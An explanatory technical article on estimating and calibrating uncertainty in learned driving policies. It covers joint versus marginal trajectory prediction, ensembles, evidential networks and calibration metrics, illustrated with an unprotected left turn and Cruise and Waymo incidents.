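# Uncertainty quantification for learned driving policies in multi-agent urban traffic

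## What does a driving policy need to be uncertain about?

Uncertainty quantification for automated driving studies how to attach probabilities, ranges or warning signals to what a vehicle's software computes about surrounding traffic and its own reliability. This is especially hard on city streets because the software must act within moments among people whose plans it cannot observe. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, already runs a driverless service in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

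Researchers call the automated vehicle under study the *ego vehicle*. Its *driving policy* is the function that turns the vehicle's observations (camera images, laser and radar returns, its own speed, and usually a map and a route) into a planned path or a control action. The policy is *learned* if engineers fit a neural network to data, mostly recordings of human driving, instead of writing the function as rules.

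### One network or several

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the older design as a pipeline of modules. Sensors collect raw data, and a localisation layer places the vehicle on a map. Perception turns the data into a list of objects. A predictor forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds, a planner picks a path for the ego vehicle, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can debug and replace each module separately.

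The weak points are the interfaces between perception, prediction and planning. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks usually give predictors noise-free records of past movement, whereas in a real car, perception errors carry through to the forecast and then to the plan. If the perception system outputs a pedestrian's position as one metre from the kerb without an error bar, the planner cannot recover the missing uncertainty.

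An *end-to-end* policy learns the whole mapping from sensors to path, with the final driving behaviour as the training target. Early versions mapped a camera image directly to a steering angle. Most current ones keep substantial internal structure, such as maps of occupied space or lists of objects. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still counts them as end-to-end as long as training couples the parts through the planning objective. This definition blurs the border with modular systems, and companies have chosen designs on both sides of it. Wayve trains a single model for the entire driving task and Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid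 whose parts train together but which still produces explicit objects and road elements. A separate onboard layer checks every path that the main model proposes.

Waymo has argued loudly for that extra layer. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end networks, and a Waymo vice-president made a similar case against competitors' single-network systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo is defending its own product, but Guan and colleagues, who do not sell robotaxis, also observe that a network that outputs only steering and throttle has little room to express uncertainty. They add that engineers can train a system end to end and still have it expose candidate paths and uncertainty estimates for another component to check.

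### A left turn

For example, the ego vehicle may have to turn left at a junction with no green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic. An oncoming car may go straight on, slow down to let the ego vehicle through, or turn right into the same side street. A pedestrian stands at the crossing on that side street, and a parked van hides part of the road. The right action may be to wait, creep forward or go, depending on small cues.

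The unprotected left turn is a standard example for good reason: *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) gives it the highest total safety load of the 21 driving behaviours it compares. The vehicle must keep track of the time gap to oncoming cars, people at the near and far crossings, the state of the traffic signal, and oncoming drivers who are also turning left.

In June 2022 a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was turning left when another vehicle came towards it at about 40 mph in a right-turn and bus lane with a 25 mph limit. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the software predicted that the other vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard. The other vehicle instead left its lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear right side. The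 police report put most of the fault on the speeding driver. Still, the vehicle's lane suggested a right turn, while its speed, which was fast for a turn, suggested it would go straight. The Cruise car stopped in a place that was safe only if the other vehicle turned.

A turn like this one involves five separate quantities, which different people and programs need for different decisions. One of these programs is a *runtime monitor*, which checks the policy during the drive and can overrule it.

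| Quantity | The question at the junction | Who would use the number, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Present state of the scene | Is anyone behind the van? How fast is the oncoming car? | The planner, to set the approach speed; the runtime monitor, to judge whether the sensors cover enough of the road |
| Latent states of others | Does the oncoming driver mean to yield? Has the pedestrian noticed the ego vehicle? | The planner, to choose between waiting, creeping and going |
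| Joint future movement | Where will the car and the pedestrian be, in combination, over the next few seconds? | The planner, to choose a path and its timing |
| The policy's own ignorance | Did the training data contain scenes like this? | The runtime monitor, to trigger a fallback; the developer, to decide which data to collect |
| Long-run rate of harm | Out of a million such turns, how many injure someone? | The developer, to decide on release; the regulator, to decide on permits, investigations and recalls |

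### What sensors miss and what people intend

Uncertainty about the present state matters most before a hazard comes into view. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, near a school at drop-off time. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, as KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported. Those speeds describe the car's reaction once the child was visible. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given the school, the hour and the children nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). To slow down for a child who might be there, a planner needs to estimate the probability that someone is in the space its sensors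 cannot reach. Many end-to-end planners make no such estimate. *SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes current systems as treating the output of perception as fully reliable even in poorly observed scenes.

No sensor can measure whether an oncoming driver intends to yield. Intentions, preferences and personality all affect how people move, and the field calls such unmeasurable properties *latent states*. The ego vehicle can at best hold a *belief*, a set of probabilities over the possibilities, and update it as evidence comes in. For example, it might give yielding a probability of 50%, then raise that to 80% when the oncoming car begins to slow.

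### Why several road users are harder than one

A forecast for a single road user has to cover several distinct futures, or *modes*. If a predictor outputs K modes for each of N road users, the scene has K^N possible combinations. Six modes each for the car, the pedestrian and a cyclist make 216 combinations, and six modes each for ten road users make about 60 million. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that combines single forecasts in this way and keeps the computation manageable by expanding only the most probable combinations at each step.

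Many of the combinations cannot happen, which is a bigger problem than their number. A *marginal* prediction forecasts each road user separately. It can still take social interactions into account, as *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins et al., 2025) notes. But the forecast for each road user averages over whatever the others may do, as *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig et al., 2025) explains, and so loses the link between one road user's choice and another's.

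Suppose the oncoming car is about to turn right into the side street. In half of such cases it goes first and the pedestrian waits; in the other half it stops and the pedestrian crosses. The marginal forecasts correctly give each of them a 50% chance of going. A planner that multiplies these forecasts gets a 25% chance that both go at once, which would be a collision, and a 25% chance that both wait, which would leave the street free for the ego vehicle, although neither ever happens. According to Konstantinidis and colleagues, the likely results in a vehicle are needlessly hard braking, very timid driving or, worse, an unsafe plan. A *joint* prediction assigns probabilities to whole scenes, so that, as *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) puts it, one road user's yielding goes together with another's proceeding.

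Other road users also react to the ego vehicle, so the policy's forecast of their behavior and its own plan depend on each other. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reviews studies showing that pedestrians at crossings often slow down or pause while they assess the traffic, and that they tend to read a low approach speed as a sign that the vehicle is yielding, especially when it is close. A car that creeps because its planner is uncertain about a pedestrian therefore gives that pedestrian a reason to step out.

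A planner can also use its own movements to reduce its uncertainty about other drivers. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), a simulated ego vehicle facing dense oncoming traffic makes small probing movements to find out whether a driver will cooperate, and then turns. One comparison planner ended in deadlock and another waited unnecessarily. The probing planner had no collisions and one deadlock in 20 runs. These runs show that the idea works, but there are far too few of them to estimate crash risk.

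### Two kinds of not knowing

*Aleatoric* uncertainty remains however much training data there is, because people in the same situation act differently. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's limited training, and more relevant data could reduce it. *Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2024) separates the two with a formula from information theory and illustrates the aleatoric kind with a car at a T-junction that is equally likely to turn left or right. At the left turn, the uncertainty is aleatoric when two oncoming drivers who look identical to the sensors may still differ in whether they yield. If the oncoming vehicle is a horse-drawn carriage and the training data contained none, the uncertainty is largely epistemic. A planner can handle aleatoric uncertainty by waiting or leaving a wider margin. High epistemic uncertainty means that the forecast itself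 may be worthless, and Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that the vehicle could then ask a human to take over. A driverless taxi has no human driver to ask, so its monitor needs a fallback such as slowing down or stopping.

The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a model with additional hidden variables can sometimes resolve what another model treats as irreducible noise. For example, a predictor that uses only positions may have to treat whether another driver yields as random. If it also tracks the driver's likely intention, another second of observation can resolve part of that uncertainty.

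Epistemic uncertainty does not always shrink with more data, although many textbooks define it that way. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition fails when all the data come from one kind of situation and the question concerns another. The same can happen at the junction. If a fleet has always waited for a clear gap, its recordings may contain nothing about how oncoming drivers respond to a car that creeps forward. A few recordings of creeping would start to reduce that uncertainty, while another million recordings of waiting would leave it unchanged. A developer who takes a high epistemic number as a reason to collect more of the same data could therefore spend a great deal without reducing it.

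### Checking the numbers

A predicted probability is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches the observed frequency. Of all the turns in which the predictor gave the oncoming driver an 80% chance of yielding, the driver should have yielded in about 80%. *Coverage* applies to forecasts that give a set of possible outcomes. If the predictor draws a region for the pedestrian's position three seconds from now, coverage is the share of cases in which the pedestrian ends up inside it. Neither property is sufficient alone. For example, a region as large as the whole junction has excellent coverage but leaves the ego vehicle no room to move.

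These frequencies depend on how the policy is tested. In *open-loop* testing, testers score the policy's outputs against recorded driving. In *closed-loop* testing, they let the policy drive, in simulation or on the road, so that its actions affect what happens next. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but a recording shows only one way the scene could have continued. If the recorded driver took the gap, the test counts waiting as an error even if waiting was sensible. Guan and colleagues give two more reasons why the two kinds of test disagree: in open-loop testing, the policy's small mistakes never add up because the recording keeps returning it to situations that a human driver reached, and other road users do not respond to it. Closed-loop simulation fixes these problems only to the extent that the simulated road users behave like real ones.

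A predictor's uncertainty estimates may be well calibrated on recordings of human drivers but lose that calibration once the ego vehicle drives differently from those drivers, because the people around it react to what it does. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* notes that researchers mostly evaluate joint predictors open-loop.

A policy's long-run rate of harm depends on which scenes a fleet meets and how often, on what the planner does with its probabilities, and on events that nobody modelled, so even well-calibrated forecasts don't determine it. The rate is defined only over a great many trips. Cruise reported one incident of the June 2022 kind in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns, a count that excludes all other kinds of left-turn failure. Developers are the first to act on such numbers. Waymo states that it deploys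 a new version of its software only after confirming "the absence of unreasonable risk" under its safety framework. The company makes this judgement about itself, and a developer would normally set out such a judgement in a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence. The regulator can act on much less evidence. NHTSA opened the Santa Monica investigation after a single minor injury and is asking how the car was designed to behave near a school.

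## How is uncertainty about other road users' movements estimated?

A predictor takes a few seconds of past positions for each road user, usually along with a map, and outputs a probability distribution over where they will go next. For the oncoming car at the left turn, it should assign some probability to each possible manoeuvre and a margin of error to each path. A single network can compute all of this in one pass. It is much harder to tell whether the network's training gives it any basis for the forecast, and researchers still disagree about how to measure this.

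### A weighted mixture of paths

Most predictors output K paths. Each path has a weight and, at every future time step, a spread:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(y;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here x is what the ego vehicle has observed and y is the road user's future position. The weight π_k is the probability of mode k, μ_k is the position that mode predicts, and the covariance matrix Σ_k sets the size and tilt of an ellipse around that position. Some predictors replace the normal distribution with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. The network outputs all the distribution's parameters in one pass. In *Mode-as-Sequence*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) timed QCNet, a strong predictor of this type, at about 69 milliseconds for six paths.

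Training is difficult because each recording shows only one future. A network has to learn from many similar scenes that drivers yield, for example, half the time. A network that output only one path would predict an average of yielding and going, which no driver does. Developers therefore often use *winner-takes-all* training, which compares all K predicted paths with the recorded one and corrects only the closest. The other paths get no correction, so they may end up unrealistic or nearly identical.

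Zhou and colleagues try to prevent this by generating the paths in order, each conditioned on those before it. Training rewards the first path that lands close enough to the recorded one and counts the rest as wrong, which encourages them to cover other possible futures. On Waymo's public driving data, the share of cases in which none of the six paths came close to the recorded one fell from 15.4% with a conventional decoder to 14.6%. The average error of the best path rose slightly, from 0.566 to 0.570 metres.

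The probabilities assigned to the predicted paths need as much care as the paths themselves. Zhou and colleagues do not require their confidence scores to sum to 1, on the grounds that a planner needs only the ranking. That is doubtful at the left turn, where "goes straight on" may rank second whether its probability is 40% or 0.4%. A planner needs the probability itself to weigh the risk of a collision against a short delay.

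The ellipses can also mislead because many models assume that errors in different directions and at different times are unrelated. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on forecasting human motion, points out that this assumption misses the correlations that make a path coherent. An oncoming driver who brakes later than predicted will be ahead of the forecast after one, two and three seconds. A planner that treats these as three independent errors will misjudge how long the gap stays open.

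### Sampling futures

A generative model produces sample futures rather than a formula for their distribution. In a *conditional variational autoencoder* (CVAE), an encoder compresses the recorded future into a few hidden numbers during training. A second network, the prior, learns to predict the distribution of those numbers from the past alone. At run time, the program draws from the prior, and a decoder turns each draw into one future. The program estimates the chance that the oncoming car yields as the fraction of these futures in which it does. *Diffusion* models refine random noise into a path through many steps, a process that Zhou and colleagues consider too slow for most onboard use.

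Estimating probabilities by counting samples requires enough of them. If 5% of drivers in the oncoming car's position would speed up, six samples miss that future about 74% of the time. More samples do not help if the prior has the wrong shape, which depends partly on a training setting that engineers choose. Konstantinidis and colleagues trained two CVAEs that differed in how strongly training penalised a gap between the prior and the encoder. In the scene they show, the model with the strong penalty produced only minor variations on one future, while the model with the weak penalty produced yielding, turning left and going straight on. Because the traffic was the same in both cases, the spread of samples depends partly on how the model was trained.

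### Comparing several networks

A mixture or generative model from a single training run represents only aleatoric uncertainty. For a horse-drawn carriage, a type of vehicle absent from its training data, it will still output six paths with uncertainty ellipses, and these won't indicate that the vehicle is unfamiliar.

A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Its forecast is the average of the members' distributions. The members should agree where the data determine the answer and extrapolate differently elsewhere, so their disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Five members need about five times the training, memory and computation of one network. However, the members can also agree where the data are inadequate, because they share training data and often their architecture. If every recorded driver yielded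 to a creeping car because the fleet crept only in front of patient drivers, all five networks will confidently predict yielding.

*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units during training. Keeping it on at run time makes each pass use a slightly different network, and the spread of the results is used in place of an ensemble's spread. This takes less training and memory than an ensemble, but the network still has to run many times. The method also assumes that the thinned-out networks differ as much as the data would allow. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) reports that dropout underestimates epistemic uncertainty in practice, and *VOLTA* (2026) cites work that attributes this to too little diversity among the thinned-out networks.

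*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) compared an ensemble with dropout on drone recordings of German highways, forecasting five seconds ahead from three seconds of history. The average position error was 0.44 metres for the ensemble, 0.54 for dropout and 0.56 for a single network without uncertainty estimates. The ensemble's forecasts also had a lower mean variance, 0.75 square metres against 1.32 for dropout. But the correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error was almost the same, 0.33 for the ensemble and 0.34 for dropout, so the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were no better at indicating which of its forecasts were bad.

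A diffusion model had the smallest calibration error of the three models before any correction, but its uncertainty correlated with its errors at only 0.05. Probabilities can evidently be about right on average and still be almost useless for identifying which forecasts to distrust. These figures come from highways, which have no pedestrians or crossing traffic, so they may not carry over to junctions.

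### Separating ignorance from unpredictability

Once there are several forecasts, a formula from information theory can split their uncertainty in two. *Entropy*, written H, measures how spread out a distribution is. In bits, it is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for a fair coin. For M ensemble members with forecasts p₁ to p_M:

$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) \;+\; I$$

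The left side, the entropy of the averaged forecast, is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members' forecasts, which counts as aleatoric. The last term, I, is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the choice of member. It is zero if all members make the same forecast and grows as their forecasts diverge, so it counts as epistemic. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls this decomposition standard for several uses, including detecting unfamiliar inputs.

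Suppose two ensemble members forecast whether the oncoming car will yield or go. If both predict 50/50, the average forecast is also 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. If one predicts 90/10 and the other 10/90, the average forecast and its entropy are unchanged, but each member's own entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A planner that receives only the average forecast cannot distinguish these two cases.

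| Member A (yield/go) | Member B (yield/go) | Total entropy | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 100/0 | 90/10 | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.052 |

The entropies usually have no exact formula when the prediction is a path rather than a choice between two outcomes. In 2024, Distelzweig and colleagues estimated them by sampling. They fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the end points that each member predicted and drew points from every mixture. They estimated the total uncertainty from how improbable the points were under the pooled mixture, and the aleatoric part from how improbable they were under each member's own mixture. The difference is the epistemic part. The procedure works with almost any predictor, and they suggest applying it to the ego vehicle's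 planned path as well.

The uncertainty estimates were tested on nuScenes, a public set of real driving scenes, using three predictors (PGP, LAformer and LaPred) and ensembles of three members. Error was the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of five predicted paths. Total uncertainty correlated with this error at 0.15 to 0.27 for single networks, 0.21 to 0.37 for dropout and 0.27 to 0.39 for deep ensembles. For each predictor, the correlation was highest with the deep ensemble and lowest with the single network.

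Even the best of these correlations, 0.39, is modest, with uncertainty accounting for about 15% of the variation in error. Some of the remaining variation is unavoidable, because even when a forecast correctly gives two outcomes equal odds, its error in any one case depends on chance.

Distelzweig and colleagues then damaged the inputs. They reversed or shuffled the target vehicle's history, blanked out half of the history for all vehicles, or deleted three quarters of the lanes. Epistemic uncertainty indicated the damage most clearly, with a median above the upper quartile for intact scenes in all but the blanked-out scenes. An ensemble that mixed the three architectures was the most robust, as one would expect if diversity matters. However, total uncertainty predicted the size of the error less well in most of the damaged scenes. The tests also imitate faulty sensors and maps, so they do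 not cover novel objects that the sensors track perfectly, such as a carriage.

A deeper objection to the formula is that mutual information is zero when two ensemble members both predict 50/50, whether drivers really do split evenly or neither network has learned anything about the situation. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this among the measure's known faults, and cites work in which existing estimators did little better than chance once the data contained substantial aleatoric uncertainty. City traffic has a great deal of aleatoric uncertainty. Young also proves that mutual information is inconsistent with the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty.

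*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that small ensembles also limit mutual information, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members or of the number of possible outcomes, whichever is smaller. With three members, it cannot exceed 1.58 bits, however strange the scene. The paper also shows that when all the members are very confident, the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part. In the last row of the table, for example, one member is certain that the car will yield and the other gives it a 90% probability, yet about four fifths of the total uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

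Larger networks tend to be more confident. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million parameters, and the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest. Adding ensemble members raised it again. They did not test traffic predictors, but a drop in epistemic uncertainty after moving to a larger model is not proof that the gaps in the data have closed.

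Chugh and Dorn use a simpler split based on variance, in which the total covariance is the average of the members' covariances plus the covariance of their mean predictions, which is the epistemic part. This split suits forecasts with a single mode. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes that variance misses disagreement about modes. For example, one member may predict that the oncoming car will either stop at once or travel 20 metres, with equal probability, while another predicts about 10 metres with a wide margin. If the two forecasts have the same mean and variance, the epistemic part is zero, although the members expect different behaviour.

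### Evidential networks

An *evidential* network is meant to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in one pass. It outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible forecasts, so a single network can be used in place of an ensemble.

Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, added such outputs to an existing predictor called HiVT. For each coordinate of each future position, their network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which define a *Normal Inverse Gamma* distribution. The predicted position is γ. The two uncertainties, both variances, are

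$$U_{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad U_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{\beta}{(\alpha - 1)\,\nu}$$

The number ν acts like a count of supporting observations. With α = 3 and β = 2, the aleatoric variance is 1 square metre. The epistemic variance is 0.1 if ν is 10 and 2 if ν is 0.5.

The probabilities of the K modes come from a *Dirichlet* distribution, which has one positive number per mode. Each mode's probability is its number divided by the sum S of all K numbers, and the uncertainty about the probabilities is K/S. Values of 3 and 3 for yielding and going give 50/50 with an uncertainty of 0.33, while values of 30 and 30 give 50/50 with an uncertainty of 0.03. In principle, this distinguishes a well-supported 50/50 prediction from one based on little evidence, which mutual information could not do when both members predicted 50/50.

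On Argoverse 2, a public collection of 250,000 driving scenes, one forecast took 5.6 milliseconds, almost nine times faster than the methods that need several passes. The average error of the closest predicted path was 0.83 metres, against 0.91 for a deep ensemble and 1.06 for both dropout and the unmodified HiVT. On the older Argoverse 1, the error was nearly the same as the ensemble's, at 0.60 metres against 0.61. With the Dirichlet output, the calibration error of the mode probabilities fell to 0.01 on Argoverse 2.

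Marvi and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty estimates identify bad forecasts. They discarded the most uncertain forecasts first and tracked the error of the rest. The evidential network scored 0.32, the ensemble 0.34, HiVT 0.37 and dropout 0.40, where lower is better. But a predictor can also score lower by making smaller errors overall. Dividing each score by the predictor's average error adjusts for this and gives 0.39 for the evidential network, 0.37 for the ensemble, 0.38 for dropout and 0.35 for HiVT. The evidential network forecasts more accurately, but there is no sign that its uncertainty ranks forecasts better.

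The method also assumes that the network's "evidence" reflects how much relevant data it was trained on. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew and aleatoric uncertainty stayed about the same, as one would want. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that a wide class of evidential methods cannot behave this way. Training pulls their output towards a target that does not depend on the number of examples, so epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with unlimited data. Their analysis mainly concerns classification, so it is most relevant to the mode probabilities, which Marvi and colleagues train with a loss that closely resembles one of those analysed.

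*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), which introduced the method for continuous quantities, denies that the method conflates the two kinds of uncertainty and reports that its epistemic estimate rises on unfamiliar data. Both sides can be right, because an estimate can be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs without being a meaningful variance, and Shen and colleagues themselves conclude that evidential networks work as such detectors. The Argoverse experiments do not resolve the disagreement, because Marvi and colleagues add the two uncertainties together before scoring them.

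### What separate forecasts leave open

If these estimators run on one road user at a time, they don't capture how one road user's choice depends on another's. For any two events with probabilities a and b, the probability of both lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). If the oncoming car yields and the pedestrian waits with probability 0.5 each, then from the separate forecasts alone, the probability that both leave the turn free could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

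If the car turns right into the side street and either it or the pedestrian always waits for the other, the value is 0. If the car goes straight, its path does not cross the pedestrian's, and both may be obeying signals that change together.

| Link between car and pedestrian | Both leave the turn free | Exactly one goes | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always waits for the other | 0 | 1 | 0 |
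| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both follow the same signal | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The dependence between two road users' movements matters less as the individual forecasts become more confident. If each leaves the turn free with probability 0.9, the probability that both do is between 0.8 and 0.9. The dependence matters most when the individual forecasts are near 50/50, which is also when better information would help the planner most.

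If eight road users each have six possible movements (modes), these can combine in 1,679,616 ways. Joint predictors therefore output only a few whole scenes, often six, with one score each. This can leave out real possibilities, because even three unrelated yes-or-no decisions produce eight different scenes.

### Three ways to build a joint predictor

Konstantinidis and colleagues compared the approaches under the same conditions, starting from one marginal predictor, SIMPL, and using Argoverse 2 scenes with five seconds of history and a six-second forecast. The *recombined* version leaves SIMPL unchanged, multiplies the scores of individual paths and keeps the six highest-scoring combinations. The *jointly trained* versions learn to output six whole scenes, and training corrects only the scene closest to the recording. One changes only the training loss, another adds a separate decoder for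 each scene, and a third also adds a transformer that passes information between the six scenes. The *generative* versions are the two CVAEs.

| Predictor | Final position error (m) | Average position error (m) | Road users in predicted collisions | Time per scene (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombined | 2.46 | 0.98 | 0.94% | 31.6 |
| Joint training, new loss only | 2.52 | 1.03 | 0.93% | 16.3 |
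| Joint training, separate decoders | 2.32 | 0.95 | 0.91% | 17.1 |
| Joint training, transformer | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.85% | 19.5 |
| Generative, weak penalty | 2.01 | 0.84 | 1.53% | 22.7 |
| Generative, strong penalty | 2.11 | 0.88 | 1.14% | 22.7 |

Changing only the loss produced less accurate positions than recombining did. The jointly trained predictor was more accurate than the recombined one only with a more capable decoder. Recombining was the slowest method, and its runtime grew by about 0.7 milliseconds per additional road user, whereas the jointly trained versions hardly slowed down in busier scenes.

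The generative models had the smallest position errors but the most predicted collisions. Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute the collisions to unrealistic combinations of the hidden numbers the program draws. Their CVAE draws a separate set for each road user. Each set depends on the whole scene, but the draws are independent, so the joint model still has some of the problems of separate forecasts. The researchers suggest using a single shared set for the scene in future work.

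The recombined predictor ignores the link between road users when it multiplies scores, yet it has almost the same collision rate as the first jointly trained one, probably because of how the predictions are scored. All these figures describe only the predicted scene closest to the recording, so a collision in any of the other five does not count. A planner cannot know in advance which scene will be closest, so it must consider all six. When Konstantinidis and colleagues looked at all six in one example, the transformer version had both vehicles suddenly reversing in one scene and stopping abruptly in another, and none of its scenes included the left turn that one driver actually made. The generative model with the weak penalty gave plausible futures throughout. This was only one example, but it shows that the standard score can miss seriously implausible predictions. The score also ignores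 the probabilities attached to the six scenes, which need a separate calibration test.

Newer joint predictors have improved on the standard measures. The parallel version of Zhou and colleagues' method won Waymo's 2025 challenge for predicting interacting road users and runs in about 48 milliseconds per scene. Its final position error was 1.69 metres, compared with 2.09 metres for the next best entry they list. Even so, in 38% of cases none of its six joint futures came close enough to what happened (28% for vehicles, 36% for pedestrians and 49% for cyclists).

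## How can one tell whether the estimates are calibrated, and can they be corrected?

A single outcome is compatible with almost any forecast, so testers can check calibration only over many cases. They group a predictor's past forecasts by probability and check whether the predicted events happened about as often as forecast. The errors they find are often easy to correct, and the correction may require fitting only one to three numbers. Detecting the errors is harder, because the leading benchmarks for traffic prediction do not measure calibration and because the average error can be small even when errors for cyclists or pedestrians are large.

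### Counting outcomes

Suppose a predictor assigned a 0.9 probability to yielding in 1,000 cases, and the oncoming driver yielded in 820 of them. A *reliability diagram* plots observed frequency against predicted probability, so this group appears at (0.9, 0.82). Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, and this point is 0.08 below it, so the predictor is overconfident. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since drivers would yield about 900 times if the predictor were calibrated, with a standard deviation of only 9.5.

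This reasoning assumes that the forecasts are independent. A predictor that runs ten times a second makes 20 forecasts about the same driver in two seconds, and they are likely to be right or wrong together. The 1,000 forecasts may then represent only 50 drivers, of whom 41 yielded. A calibrated predictor would do at least this badly about 6% of the time.

A full diagram covers the predictor's other forecasts too:

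| Stated probability of yielding | Forecasts | Driver yielded | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 820 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 140 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group, or bin. In the notation of *Probabilistic Approach for Road-Users Detection* (2021), slightly adapted:

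$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|f_m - \bar{p}_m\bigr|$$

Here n_m is the number of forecasts in bin m, n is the total, f_m is the observed frequency and p̄_m is the average stated probability. The example gives 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes two alternatives. One weights all bins equally, which gives 0.077 in the example, and the other uses only the largest gap, which is 0.15.

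*Marginal* calibration is a weaker test, which requires only that the forecasts, averaged over all cases, match the overall distribution of outcomes. The example predictor nearly passes because its errors at 0.9 and 0.2 largely cancel, giving an average forecast of 0.64 when 63% of drivers yielded. *Marginally calibrated response distributions for end-to-end learning in autonomous driving* (2021) applies marginal calibration to driving policies.

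### Calibrated and useless

A forecaster that always states 0.63 has an ECE of zero on these data, but it is useless at the junction because it gives the planner the same number for a braking car and an accelerating one. It lacks *sharpness*, the concentration of forecasts near 0 and 1. Sharpness depends on the forecasts alone, so it helps only if they are also right.

A *proper scoring rule* accounts for both properties. It is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, name two common ones. The *negative log-likelihood* is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. If drivers yield with frequency q and the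 forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, and it is zero only when p = q. The second is the unpredictability that remains within the group. A sharper predictor lowers it by separating drivers who will probably yield from those who probably won't.

| Forecaster | ECE | Average p(1 − p), lower is sharper | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
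|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.63 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.659 |
| The predictor (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.07 | 0.152 | 0.202 | 0.600 |
| The same, corrected (0.82, 0.5, 0.35) | 0 | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.573 |

Both scoring rules rank the corrected predictor first, the overconfident one second, and the constant one last. ECE alone does not distinguish the corrected predictor from the constant one.

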